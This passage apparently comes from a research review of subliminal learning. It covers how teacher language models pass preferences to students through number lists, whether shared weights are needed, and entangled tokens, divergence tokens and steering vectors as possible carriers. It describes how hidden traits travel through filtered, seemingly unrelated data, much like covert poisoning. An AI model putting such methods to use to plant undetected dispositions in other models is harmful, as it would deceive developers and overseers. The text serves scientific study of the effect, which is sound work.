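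Feng and colleagues found that a penalty on weight changes helps a large LoRA student acquire a teacher's preference, and this suggests another explanation. The penalty may keep the student closer to lazy training, where the link between numbers and animals keeps its initial strength. Measuring the cross-kernel in students trained with and without the penalty would test this.

In the largest recent measurements, some fine-tuning is far from linear. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) put the weight changes of published models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights into the first-order formula. They compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given text, with reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards for its own correct answers.

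| Starting model | Fine-tuned model | Method | KL divergence from first-order formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Supervised | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | Supervised | 17.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | Reinforcement | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview | Reinforcement | 0.13 |
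| Qwen3-8B-Base | GT-Qwen3-8B-Base | Reinforcement | 0.04 |
| Qwen3-4B | Polaris-4B-Preview | Reinforcement | 0.05 |

The model in the first row is a real case of distillation, trained on text from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The formula fails completely for this student, since a divergence of 12.7 means that it typically gives the student's own tokens about three millionths of the probability that the student gives them.

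In other measurements, supervised fine-tuning also rotated the main directions of the models' internal activations much further than reinforcement learning did, and in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct it changed the kernel far more. The type of training may not itself explain the difference, because the supervised runs may simply have moved the models further from their starting points. When Nguyen and colleagues continued reinforcement learning for longer, the linear approximation began to break down there too.

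*Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026), however, describes the linear approximation as empirically supported for pretrained language models, and *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) reports a check on LLaMA-3-8B that favours lazy training. Both are compatible with the failures if the approximation holds for some training runs and not others. Short, gentle fine-tuning on a task the model can almost do already may be close to linear, while long supervised training on another model's reasoning is not.

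A typical number-list student, with a small adapter and ten thousand short lists, lies between these cases. The lists are easy for the model to continue, which favours lazy training, but students often train on them for several epochs, and some name the teacher's favourite in most of their answers. None of these regime studies measured such a student. The best support for the linear formula comes from Chen and colleagues' steering-vector experiment, in which they deliberately kept the vector small.

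### When feature learning weakens or strengthens transfer

The shared-weight network can also act as teacher and student. Suppose the teacher trains only on the trait output $t=bw$, so that its $a$ stays at the starting value. The student then starts from the same weights and learns to match the teacher's carrier output $y=aw$. If both trained linearly, the student would acquire a quarter of the teacher's trait change whatever the starting weights. Under gradient flow, the share varies widely:

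| All weights start at | Teacher's trait | Student's final trait | Share of the change transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 → 101 | 100.25 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 → 1 | 0.03 | 2% |
| 1 | 1 → 0.01 | 0.32 | 69% |

In the second row, the teacher builds its trait by raising both $b$ and $w$ tenfold, but its carrier output reflects only the change in $w$. The student fits that output partly by raising its own $a$, so its $w$ rises to just 0.32, and its $b$ doesn't rise at all. In the third row, the teacher removes the trait by shrinking both weights. The student again learns only about $w$, but because the trait depends on the product of $b$ and $w$, shrinking $w$ is enough to remove most of it. If real traits depend on several components working together, students may lose a trait from a teacher more easily than they gain one. A network with three weights is weak evidence for that, but an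 experiment could compare how easily students gain and lose the same trait.

Feature learning can also change which part of the teacher the student copies. Woodworth and colleagues analysed networks whose effective weights $\beta_i$ are differences of squares, which are similar to the product $aw$. When many solutions fit the data equally well, training from very large starting weights finds the one with the smallest sum of squares, which spreads the change over many features. If the starting weights are very small, training instead finds the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, which concentrates the change on a few features.

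Suppose that the carrier outputs determine only that $\beta_1+0.8\beta_2=1$. A lazy student ends near (0.61, 0.49), and a student deep in the rich regime ends near (1, 0). If the teacher's weights are (1, 0), the rich student recovers them, including the part that is invisible in linear theory. If the teacher's weights are (0, 1.25), the rich student fits the same outputs with the wrong feature, and a trait that depends on the second feature doesn't transfer.

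Feature learning should help when the teacher differs from the student in a few features that also explain its carrier outputs simply. It can then also greatly reduce the data needed. In a regression with $d$ features of which only $r$ matter, the rich limit requires on the order of $r\log d$ examples, while the lazy solution requires on the order of $d$. However, getting very close to the rich limit requires exponentially small starting weights, whereas fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights.

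### Rebuilding a teacher's features

A student can recover the teacher's representation exactly if it has no other way to fit the outputs. In the second row of the table, the student matched the teacher's carrier output with $w=0.32$, while the teacher had $w=1$. If the experimenter freezes the student's $a$ at 0.1, the only solution is $w=1$. The student's trait then rises by 0.09 instead of 0.02. The trait is still far below the teacher's because the teacher also changed $b$, which does not affect the carrier output.

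A student may also learn a teacher's feature without starting from the teacher's weights. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) studies a teacher that labels data for a student with broader pretraining. In the paper's nonlinear model, the correct answer combines an easy component, specific to the task, with a hard one that many tasks share. The teacher has learned only the easy component, and the student has learned only the hard one in pretraining. The student, a two-layer network, then takes one gradient step on its first layer using the teacher's labels. It learns the easy component and keeps the hard one, so it can outperform its teacher.

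In their linear model, by contrast, the teacher and student each fit a regression with a penalty on large weights, and the student can outperform the teacher only by making up for too weak a penalty in the teacher's training. If the teacher's penalty was at or above its best value, the student never outperforms it.

Both models concern accuracy on the imitated task and don't directly address traits. But in the nonlinear model, a student can acquire a feature from a teacher's outputs while keeping dispositions of its own that those outputs don't contradict. This also suggests how a trait might pass between models with different architectures, as Tang and colleagues observed, since the student needs only the ability to learn the feature and outputs that depend on it.

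## Must teacher and student start from the same weights?

The one-step theorem of Cloud and colleagues assumes that the student starts from the same weights as the teacher. These are random weights for a digit classifier and pretrained weights for a language model, since teacher and student are normally copies of one finished model. The theorem does not show that transfer requires a shared start, so any argument that it does must rely on experiments and ideas about the mechanism.

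### The case for yes

Cloud and colleagues found that number lists from one base model did not pass that model's preferences on to a different base model. Brockers and colleagues report getting transfer between architectures only by first training the student to imitate the teacher. Li and colleagues' digit student, described earlier, scored at chance when it started from different random weights from its teacher's.

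*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports a similar failure to transfer an ability between different models. The teacher was a version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B that was better at counting letters, and students trained on its answers to ordinary instructions. Students built on the same Qwen model improved at letter counting by 16.8 to 32.5 percentage points, depending on the set-up. A student built on a different model, Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. Direct training on letter counting raised Nemotron's score to 80.9%, so it could learn the task.

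Blank and colleagues suggest a reason for such failures. They checked whether steering a model toward a trait makes it better at predicting number lists that carry the trait. Steering helped within a model family but less reliably across models, so they conclude that subliminal learning relies on parts of the steering direction that are specific to one model.

Hadley and Gultepe go further and compare the teacher to a random network. On their account, accidental connections in the teacher's weights make a prompt about owls change the numbers it produces, so even prompts about similar animals, such as lions and tigers, need not produce similar numbers. Since nothing in the numbers refers to owls, only a student with the same accidental connections can acquire a preference for owls from them.

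To test this, they added random noise to the weights of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken transfer if the preference is carried by meaningful associations, which noise would obscure, but strengthen it if the preference is carried by accidental connections, which noise would add. Averaged over ten random seeds, transfer became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Llama.

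This is good evidence that shared accidental structure can carry a trait, although the noise may also have made the models easier for any fine-tuning to shift. The result does not show that the structure has to be shared. Giving teacher and student different noise would test that directly, but Hadley and Gultepe note that they did not try this. Their argument for a shared start also depends on separate models not developing the same connections when trained on similar data.

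### What changes when the weights differ

The first-order rule applies to any student, whatever weights its teacher has. Only the guarantee about the direction of the change depends on a shared start. Suppose the teacher takes one step on its own task and the student then takes one step toward the teacher's carrier outputs, with a squared-error loss. Let $M_T$ and $M_S$ be the cross-kernels between trait and carrier outputs in the teacher and the student. The student's trait outputs $z$ change by

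$$\Delta z\approx-\eta\,\eta_T\,M_SM_T^{\top}\,\nabla_z L_T$$

plus a term for how the two models already differed. A control student that imitates the same teacher model without the trait picks up the extra term too, so subtracting the control's score removes it.

If the teacher and student share weights, $M_S=M_T$, which gives the product form described earlier. If their weights differ, copying the teacher can either raise or lower the student's score for the teacher's disposition. Suppose that training a teacher to favour owls raises its output for 7 by 2 units and lowers its output for 4 by 1. In a student with the same connections, the owl score is tied to 7 with strength 2 and to 4 with strength −1, so copying those shifts raises the score by 2 × 2 + (−1) × (−1) = 5 units, times the step size. With the same step size, the score rises by only 2 units if it is tied to 7 with strength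 1 and has no tie to 4. It falls by 5 if the student's connections have the opposite signs to the teacher's.

Independent random connections would produce gains and losses that average to zero, as the random-network account predicts. But the formula requires only that the connections be similar. Identical weights guarantee that similarity, and there may be other ways to achieve it.

### Matching only the output layers

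Brockers and colleagues also found transfer in the digit experiment when the student shared only some of the teacher's starting weights. They gave parts of the student new random weights before it trained on noise, and repeated each version with 20 seeds. Replacing the first hidden layer, the second, or both made transfer less efficient, but it returned once there were enough auxiliary outputs. With both hidden layers replaced, only the two readouts still matched the teacher's starting weights. In the standard network with ten auxiliary outputs, the readouts contain about 2% of the 271,892 weights.

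Replacing the auxiliary readout severely weakened transfer, and replacing the class readout eliminated it. Brockers and colleagues explain these results with two conditions:

- The student must learn the teacher's internal representation well enough for it to carry over from noise to real digits. This mainly requires compatible auxiliary readouts.
- The student's class readout must be close to the teacher's final one, because the student never trains its own.

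The first condition can hold even if the hidden layers start out completely different. If the auxiliary readouts are the same, a student that matches $m$ outputs also matches the teacher's representation in up to $m$ of $d$ directions. The class readout can use whatever part of the class signal lies in those directions, on average about $m/d$ of it. With 10 outputs and 256 coordinates, this is about 4%, so a student with new hidden layers needs to match many outputs.

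With 500 outputs, the student can recover all 256 coordinates of the representation. Brockers and colleagues tried this with a million noise images per epoch, and froze the teacher's class readout and the student's auxiliary readout. The student started with random hidden layers, yet it reached 96.8% accuracy on digits, compared with the teacher's 96.9%.

The cross-kernels support the same conclusion. The part of the cross-kernel that depends on the hidden layers, $K_g$, is roughly a multiple of the identity in a very wide random network, whatever its weights. Two such networks with the same readouts therefore have roughly proportional cross-kernels, so even the first step should tend to help.

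Transfer also occurred when Brockers and colleagues gave the student a different architecture by removing a hidden layer, adding one, or using a convolutional network with about as many weights as the teacher. Very narrow students could not reproduce the teacher's outputs, while very wide ones mostly fitted the noise images without generalizing. The students' accuracy also fell faster than the teacher's as the number of character classes rose.

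A mismatch has different effects in the two readouts. If the class readout is random, every assignment of class names to its outputs is equally likely, so average accuracy is 10% however well the student has learned the representation. A single student can still exceed 20% by chance, so it is worth running many seeds. Small errors in this readout reduce accuracy only slightly, because the drop grows with the square of their size.

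A mismatched auxiliary readout instead distorts what the student learns. If an experimenter adds noise $r$ times as large as the readout's own weights, the average cosine between the student's and teacher's weight changes falls to at most $1/\sqrt{1+r^2}$ of its value without noise, or at most 71% when the noise is as large as the weights. The student trains this readout, so it can partly undo the distortion, but only if its hidden layers started close to the teacher's. If the hidden layers and the auxiliary readout are both random, the theory predicts no transfer.

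Teacher and student readouts that match at the start can also drift apart during training. In wide networks, the student's auxiliary readout drifts. The teacher's class readout also moves during the teacher's own training, while the student keeps the initial version. If the teacher's class readout rotates far, the student's version can no longer decode the teacher's features.

These experiments show that most of the starting weights can differ, but the networks still shared their readouts. Separately pretrained language models share no weights, but their output layers may become compatible because the models learn the same vocabulary from similar text. Brockers and colleagues cite evidence that models in one family often place tokens in similar relative positions. They leave open whether transfer can occur between families with different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens.

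### Transfer between separately pretrained models

Some reports of transfer between language models are weak evidence on this question because the teacher's outputs were ordinary prose. In phantom transfer, a teacher with a preference answers everyday instructions, and a filter removes answers that mention the thing it prefers. Feng and colleagues note that the remaining text still contains subtle traces that people and language models can often identify, so a student may not need any accidental connections to learn from it. They also found weak transfer between different base models.

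Tang and colleagues made the most systematic test with number lists. They used versions of Pythia, a family of small open models, that differed in their random initialization, the order of their pretraining data, or both. They also used OLMo models with a billion weights, pretrained on different collections of text. They fine-tuned each teacher to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with a particular animal, then trained students on 10,000 number lists it generated. Control students trained on lists from the same base model without the preference.

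For each pair of models, they tried about ten teachers and 30 to 56 sets of training settings for the student. They then counted the students that gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than every control student for that pair did. The gains are in percentage points, relative to the control with the same settings:

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs | Largest gain |
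|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia, same initialization, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia, different initialization, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo, same initialization, different text | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| OLMo, different initialization, same text | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
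| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia with 160 million and 410 million weights | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Chance does not explain these counts. Among the Pythia pairs that differed in both respects, 5,010 of 26,879 runs beat every control, while randomly relabelling treated and control runs produced more than 586 such runs in only 5% of relabellings. The last two rows are especially clear evidence that teacher and student need not start from the same weights, because models of different sizes or architectures cannot do so. Tang and colleagues found transfer in both directions.

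Some transfer therefore occurs without a shared start, but a shared start makes it much stronger. The pooled medians exaggerate part of the difference, because dogs account for 55% of the Pythia runs with the same initialization and a different data order, but only 25% of those with both different. For dogs alone, the shares are 54% and 14%, and the medians are 10.4 and 5.6 points. The same-model figures for dogs are far higher, at 96% and 49.0 points. Small gains can also be large relative to the starting probabilities, which are only about 0.1% to 1.2% for the tested animals in untrained Pythia models with 160 million weights.

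"Same initialization" in the table means that teacher and student had the same random weights before pretraining. The one-step theorem requires them to have the same weights at the start of fine-tuning, which is true only in the two same-model rows. So the theorem does not cover the other pairs, even those that began pretraining from identical weights.

Tang and colleagues repeated the pretraining of Pythia-160M with the same initialization, data order and nominal settings, but on different hardware. Small numerical differences accumulated, and transfer between the original and the rerun was only about as strong as between models trained with different data orders. Transfer seems to depend most on teacher and student being copies of the same finished network.

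A common initialization still helped in Pythia, raising the average gain for dogs by about seven points over pairs that shared neither initialization nor data order. Sharing only the data order had no clear benefit. In OLMo, a common initialization made no detectable difference. Pretraining may therefore give separate models some of the same connections, as Hadley and Gultepe's condition allows. Some of the transfer may also not need intricate connections, because in Pythia the frequencies of the numbers alone carry much of the preference. Comparing the cross-kernels of separately trained models would show whether their connections are similar.

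The table is better evidence that transfer can happen than that it usually does. A test based on the highest control score can detect rare successes that an average would hide, but it does not show that transfer is likely with any particular settings. Between Pythia and OLMo, 86% of runs did not beat the highest control score, and the median gain excludes them. This low success rate also makes the null result in *Beyond Owls* less surprising, since an experiment with one model pair and few settings could easily miss an effect that appears in a minority of runs.

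The strongest cross-model results in Pythia often came after long training that also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text. Their controls deteriorated similarly without acquiring the preference, so deterioration alone does not explain the effect. Weaker transfer was detectable much earlier, and the OLMo students' language modelling hardly suffered. But a developer would probably not keep a Pythia student that had deteriorated so much, so the largest gains are a poor guide to practical distillation.

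All these students were small base models without instruction training, and the traits were preferences for animals and a few trees and colours. Pythia and OLMo also have similar tokenizers. The results show that subliminal learning doesn't require teacher and student to start from the same weights, but they don't show how often it would occur between large chat models from different developers.

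### Soft labels across models

Transfer between different models worked much better with soft labels. Tang and colleagues had each student continue ordinary text and trained it to match the teacher's probabilities for every next token. The teachers had learned a preference for bears from synthetic documents. The preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, which included Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights, an OLMo model from AMD, and two generations of Qwen. Transfer was defined as an average gain of at least two points with a 95% confidence interval above zero. In all four failures, a teacher with at least a billion weights taught Pythia-160M.

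Starting the teacher and student from the same model had no consistent advantage here. In 13 of the 30 pairings, the student's preference for bears increased more than it did with a teacher built on the student's own base model. In five of those 13, the teacher had a weaker preference for bears than the teacher that shared the student's base model.

But soft labels also let the student learn the trait more directly, from the teacher's probabilities for animal names. Tang and colleagues tested this in training that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position. When they removed the names of ten animals from the loss, almost no transfer remained from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M, but some remained between copies of Pythia-160M.

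Much of the cross-model transfer with soft labels may therefore come from direct imitation of the probabilities for animal names. Any student with the same vocabulary can do that, whatever its weights. The comparison used only two sizes of Pythia and one preference, but it suggests that starting from the same weights matters more when the student can't imitate those probabilities directly. The soft-label pairings also required compatible tokenizers, because the loss compares the two models token by token.

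### Sending and receiving as separate abilities

Swapping teacher and student often changed how much transferred. With soft labels, Pythia-160M passed its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion weights, but acquired little from any of them. With number lists, OLMo models pretrained on one collection of web text were comparatively strong teachers, while those pretrained on another were comparatively strong students.

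The one-step formula cannot easily explain this asymmetry. For a single trait, $M_S$ and $M_T$ each have one row, and the inner product of the two rows is the same whichever model is the teacher. If both models train with the same step sizes and respond equally to the teacher's training, transfer should be equal in both directions. The asymmetry must come from something else, such as how strongly fine-tuning changes a teacher's carrier outputs or how the connections change over many steps.

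Tang and colleagues investigated the two roles by using checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in its pretraining. They made a teacher from each of 13 checkpoints between 75,000 and 143,000 steps and paired it with a student from every one of them. If $t$ is the teacher's checkpoint and $s$ the student's, they could describe the results well with

$$\text{transfer}_{ts}\approx a_t\,b_s+c\,e^{-|t-s|/L}$$

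Here $a_t$ measures how well a checkpoint passes on the preference as a teacher, and $b_s$ measures how well a checkpoint picks it up as a student. The last term adds a bonus for checkpoints that are close together in training, and $L$ sets how quickly the bonus fades with distance. Across 13 such grids, the formula explained 90% to 97% of the variation in results that Tang and colleagues had not used to fit it. It also worked well for three of four OLMo models, but explained only 70% of the variation for the fourth. All the checkpoints in a grid come from a single pretraining run, so the formula may not apply to models that were pretrained separately.

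The ability to pass on a trait through unrelated data did not develop together with the ability to acquire one from such data. In Pythia-160M, number lists from the checkpoint at 85,000 steps gave later checkpoints a stronger preference than they gave that checkpoint itself, which learned little from any teacher. Both abilities also differ from learning a trait directly. Even much earlier checkpoints could learn an almost perfect preference through direct fine-tuning, but transfer through their numbers remained weak.

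The order was especially clear with soft labels. Models became able to send between 1,000 and 2,000 steps of pretraining, and to receive between 2,000 and 4,000. In all 33 grids that tested this, a teacher from step 2,000 could influence later students, while later teachers with stronger preferences had almost no effect on a student from step 2,000. Soft-label transfer began much earlier in pretraining than the sharp rise with number lists, but the experiments also used different teachers and training text, so the type of label may not be the reason.

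Because the abilities are separate, a copy of the teacher's base model is not always the most susceptible student. In 70 of 72 Pythia comparisons that used the same teachers and number lists, the copy acquired more of the teacher's preference than the other model at every point measured. In the remaining two, the copy's preference was stronger early in training but later declined, while the other student's kept growing and overtook it. If a test on copies of one model finds little transfer, that model may be poor at acquiring dispositions, and its outputs could still affect a different student.

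## What carries a trait through unrelated text?

A teacher that favours owls can pass on that preference through number lists only if its lists differ from those of a teacher without it. Some researchers have looked for the difference in particular numbers, particular positions in the lists, and how often each number appears. Others have looked at how the preference changes the teacher's activations.

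### Entangled tokens

In *It's Owl in the Numbers* (2025), Zur, Loftus and colleagues proposed that the output layer links certain numbers to certain animals. To compute a token's logit, a language model takes the inner product of its final internal state $h$ with a vector $u$ stored for that token. The model has tens of thousands of tokens but only a few thousand coordinates in $h$, so the stored vectors can't all be orthogonal. If the vectors for "owl" and "087" have a positive inner product, moving $h$ in the direction of the "owl" vector also raises the logit of "087". Zur and colleagues call such tokens entangled.

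On this account, a prompt about owls makes the teacher write "087" slightly more often. The student learns to write "087" more often too, which raises its probability of writing "owl". Entanglement is therefore a special case of the cross-kernel, in which the overlap $u_{\text{owl}}\cdot u_{087}$ links the carrier output to the trait output.

Without any training, Zur and colleagues raised the probability that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct named the cat as its favourite animal from 1% to 90% by telling it "You love the number 23". Similar prompts worked for 12 of 18 animals, while ordinary subliminal learning had worked for 7 of the 18. For most animals, the entangled numbers also appeared more often in lists written under that animal's prompt than in those written under other animals' prompts.

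But a number in a prompt can affect a model through all its layers, so the result does not show that the link lies in the output layer. Qwen also writes numbers one digit at a time, so "23" has no output vector of its own that could overlap with the one for "cat".

Entangled numbers usually have low probability, so Zur and colleagues also tried removing unlikely numbers. When GPT-4.1 nano wrote lists using only tokens with a probability above 5%, the success rate for owls fell from 60% to about 28%. Unlikely tokens, though not necessarily entangled ones, evidently contribute to the transfer, but much of the effect remained without them.

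*Was it owl a dream*, a forum post about one night's work on Llama-3.2-1B, looked for entanglement directly. The animal prompt's effect on the animal's logit grew from layer to layer, while its effect on the logits of the supposedly entangled numbers stayed almost flat. The prompt also tended to shift the logits of all numbers together. With the peacock prompt they rose by about 9, and with the octopus prompt none rose. A common shift leaves the numbers' relative probabilities unchanged, so it would not change which numbers the teacher writes. Picking the few numbers whose logits rose most will always produce apparent favourites, even from noise. The post describes its results as inconclusive.

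The strongest objection to entanglement is that students still acquired the preference when the training data contained no entangled tokens (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, 2026). Entanglement also predicts the wrong kind of change in the student. If training only raised the logit of "cat", the student should name cats more often whatever the question, but Blank and colleagues report that their students never gave "cat" as their least favourite animal. In Tang and colleagues' Pythia students, the teacher's animal gained 29 to 47 percentage points on prompts about preferences and only 1.8 points on unrelated prompts.

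### Divergence tokens

Schrodi and colleagues looked instead for positions that distinguish one teacher from another. They took a list written by a cat-loving teacher and checked which token teachers with other favourite animals would have chosen at each position, given the same preceding text. At most positions, all the teachers would have chosen the same token. The tokens at the remaining positions, about 5% to 18% of the total, are called divergence tokens.

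To test whether divergence tokens matter, the researchers trained students on the full lists but computed the loss on only some positions. The preference still transferred when the loss covered only the divergence tokens, but little or none of it transferred when the loss covered only the other tokens. The other teachers were used only to identify the divergence tokens, and none of their text entered the training data.

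This result makes sense for teachers that always write their most likely token, a method called greedy decoding. Given the same preceding text, two such teachers write different next tokens only at divergence tokens, so only those positions can be used to tell which teacher wrote the list. Transfer still occurred with greedy decoding in these experiments, so it does not depend on students reconstructing the teacher's small probabilities from thousands of random samples, although sampling may still add information in the usual set-up.

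Schrodi and colleagues then used the divergence tokens to find the layers involved. The first mention of the animal in the teacher's prompt had a large effect in the early layers, and training a single early layer of the student was enough to give it the preference.

The effect was easy to disrupt. Rewording the prompts that asked for numbers mostly suppressed transfer, even when the biased teacher did the rewording. Mixing lists from a Qwen teacher and a Gemma teacher with the same favourite animal usually suppressed it too. Rewording may matter because a number that is a divergence token after one prompt, and so reveals the teacher's preference, may be what any teacher would write after another.

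Transfer can survive a different kind of paraphrasing. Blank and colleagues had a Llama teacher that preferred tigers paraphrase a dataset of everyday instructions and answers, and students trained on the result acquired the preference. The teacher chose the words that the students learned to write, whereas rewording in the number experiment separated the teacher's numbers from the prompts that had produced them.

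The masking experiments are strong causal evidence about where the signal is, but they don't show how training on an unusual digit leads a student to prefer cats.

### A prompt that acts like a vector

Blank and colleagues propose an answer based on steering vectors. They recorded a model's activations $h$ just before it began its reply to a request for numbers, once with the prompt about cats and once with a neutral prompt. The average difference is the teacher vector. The student vector is the corresponding difference between the trained student and the untrained reference model, both with the neutral prompt:

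$$v_{\text{teacher}}=\operatorname{average}_x\left[h_{\text{ref}}(\text{cat},x)-h_{\text{ref}}(\text{neutral},x)\right]$$

$$v_{\text{student}}=\operatorname{average}_x\left[h_{\text{student}}(\text{neutral},x)-h_{\text{ref}}(\text{neutral},x)\right]$$

During training, the student's shift became closely aligned with the teacher vector, while the cosine stayed at about 0.1 for students trained on neutral lists. After Blank and colleagues subtracted the average over traits, each student's vector still matched its own teacher's and was nearly orthogonal to the other teachers' vectors, so the alignment does not come only from a component that all the animal prompts share.

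They then intervened on both vectors to test whether they cause the transfer:

| Intervention | Tests whether the vector is | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the teacher vector while the prompted teacher writes its lists | Necessary | Students acquire almost none of the preference |
| Add the teacher vector, without any prompt, while the model writes its lists | Sufficient | Students acquire the preference |
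| Reset the trained student's activations along the student vector to the untrained model's values | Necessary | More than half of the preference disappears |
| Add the student vector to the untrained model | Sufficient | The model names the animal much more often |

The results were similar when the carrier task was writing code and when the teacher had acquired its preference through fine-tuning, although the fine-tuned teacher's students named the cat in only 19.2% of answers. Adding their student vector to the untrained model reproduced 58% of the preference.

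A single vector reproduces only part of the prompt's effect on the lists. Blank and colleagues measured how well the unprompted model predicted the cat-loving teacher's numbers. Adding the teacher vector at one position in the text closed about 32% of the gap between how well the model predicted them with no prompt and with the real one.

The account also explains why preferences for some animals fail to transfer. For each of 16 animals, Blank and colleagues added the teacher vector to untrained Qwen and counted how often it named that animal. This frequency had a correlation of 0.752 with the preference that students acquired. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on the model's answers, and students did not acquire those preferences. The peacock vector strongly affected the model's answers, but the preference did not transfer after two epochs. After ten, students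 named peacocks about as often as the steered model did.

The experiments with random vectors show that a student can learn a vector without acquiring a trait. Students learned to predict the lists of randomly steered teachers better than the untrained model could, and their activations shifted in the teachers' direction. The same happened with vectors for baby talk and Gen-Z slang, which had only weakly changed the teachers' own style. None of these students acquired a recognizable trait, because the vectors did not represent one strongly enough.

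A vector for cats can therefore change what a model says about animals and also shift the probabilities of digits, through connections that have nothing to do with cats. Filtering removes text that shows the first effect, but the student can still learn the vector from the second, and it then acquires both effects.

### What the vector adds to the theorem

The one-step theorem does not cover a prompted teacher, because prompting does not change the teacher's weights. But if a prompt acts like a constant vector $v$ added to a layer's activations, its effect is the same as adding $v$ to that layer's bias, the weights whose contribution does not depend on the input. The teacher can then be treated as a model with changed weights, and the teacher displacement is $v$ instead of zero.

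If the student can train the same bias, the theorem's argument applies with $v$ in place of $D$, so the student's first step does not point away from the teacher's vector. Chen and colleagues recovered a known vector in this setting. A LoRA student usually has no trainable bias, but its adapter can imitate one if the activations at a layer share a common component, by turning that component into a nearly constant output.

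This extends the theorem only as far as a constant vector approximates the prompt, and it still does not guarantee that a particular trait transfers. The effect is also weak in language models. Blank and colleagues found that lists from a cat-loving teacher moved the activations along the teacher vector consistently but only slightly more than neutral lists did, and that their student models needed an adaptive optimizer to build on this small difference.

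The vector account does not cover the digit classifier. When Blank and colleagues trained only the student classifier's biases, its accuracy stayed near 10%. Even for language models, they do not claim that one vector explains everything. They chose the layer and strength separately for each intervention, so the experiments show that an effective vector exists, but not that the prompt acts at one identifiable place.

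### Evidence against a single vector

Hadley and Gultepe compared students of prompted teachers with students of steered teachers in Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Only the students of steered teachers reproduced the steering vector at the layer where the teacher had received it, although the students of prompted teachers often had preferences that were at least as strong.

Hadley and Gultepe built the vector for this comparison from requests such as "Tell me about cats", whereas Blank and colleagues got theirs by measuring what a cat-loving prompt does when the model is about to write numbers. A student could match one vector without matching the other.

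Hadley and Gultepe's other test avoids this difficulty. They froze the student's weights and trained only an added vector on the number lists. With lists from steered teachers, the vector transferred the preference more strongly than a full LoRA adapter did. With lists from prompted teachers, it did not transfer the preference reliably. They conclude that a prompt changes activations at every layer and position in ways that a single vector may not capture.

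This is the strongest evidence against the vector account, but it comes from a vector trained at only one layer of each model. Blank and colleagues added the student vector at all layers in their main Qwen tests. Training vectors at several layers on the prompted lists would show whether the disagreement is about vectors in general or only about where to put them.

Tang and colleagues question the evidence from steerability. Among 102 fine-tuned Pythia teachers that favoured dogs, the effect of a teacher's vector had a rank correlation of 0.80 with transfer, but the strength of the teacher's preference predicted transfer slightly better. After controlling for that preference, they found no detectable relationship between steerability and transfer. Blank and colleagues compared different animals instead of different teachers for the same animal, so the same control might not remove their correlation,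 though it would still be worth applying.

### When the data contain the trait but the student misses it

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, offer another reason why some traits fail to transfer. They keep the model's weights fixed and ask which system prompt best predicts the teacher's lists. If $s^*$ is the teacher's prompt, the average loss under another prompt $s$ is

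$$L(s)=\text{constant}+\operatorname{average}_x D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p(\cdot\mid x,s^*)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x,s)\right)$$

The KL divergence is zero when $s=s^*$, so no prompt predicts the lists better than the one that produced them. Under mild conditions, no other prompt predicts them as well. These results hold for unlimited, unfiltered data, but real datasets are finite and filtered.

To search for the prompt, Hu and colleagues first trained a sequence of 128 continuous vectors to stand in for it. They asked the model to put these vectors into words, then looked for the wording that best predicted the numbers. With number lists from Qwen teachers that favoured cats, dogs, eagles or owls, the recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs.

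The method also recovered the animal from some datasets that gave ordinary students no preference for it. Those datasets must have contained information about the animal that the students' training failed to use. When Hu and colleagues added extra tokens to the student's system prompt, or trained only the vectors that represent its input tokens, transfer increased, even in models that had shown none before.

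This makes failed transfer weaker evidence that a trait is weakly represented. In linear theory, the Fisher matrix depends on which weights are trained, so a trait that lies in flat directions for a LoRA adapter may lie in steeper ones for a change to the prompt.

### Number frequencies

These accounts leave open how much of the signal depends on order and context. Tang and colleagues tested this by removing both. They counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's 10,000 completions. Then they took lists written by the unbiased base model and replaced every number in the completions with an independent random draw from those frequencies. The new numbers had no relation to the prompt or to one another.

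These lists produced 40% to 92% as much transfer as the teacher's own lists across four animals and three versions of Pythia-160M. They produced only 5% to 36% as much in four OLMo models, tested on a preference for elephants.

When Tang and colleagues kept the same set of frequencies but assigned them to different numbers with the same number of digits, transfer fell close to the control level in five of six comparisons. Transfer therefore depended on which numbers were repeated, not just on how repetitive the data was.

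Shuffling gave very different results in larger chat models. Moving a teacher's numbers between its responses preserves their frequencies but destroys their order and their match with the prompts. Tang and colleagues report that this sharply reduced transfer in Cloud and colleagues' original study with GPT-4.1 nano and in Schrodi and colleagues' study with Qwen and Gemma.

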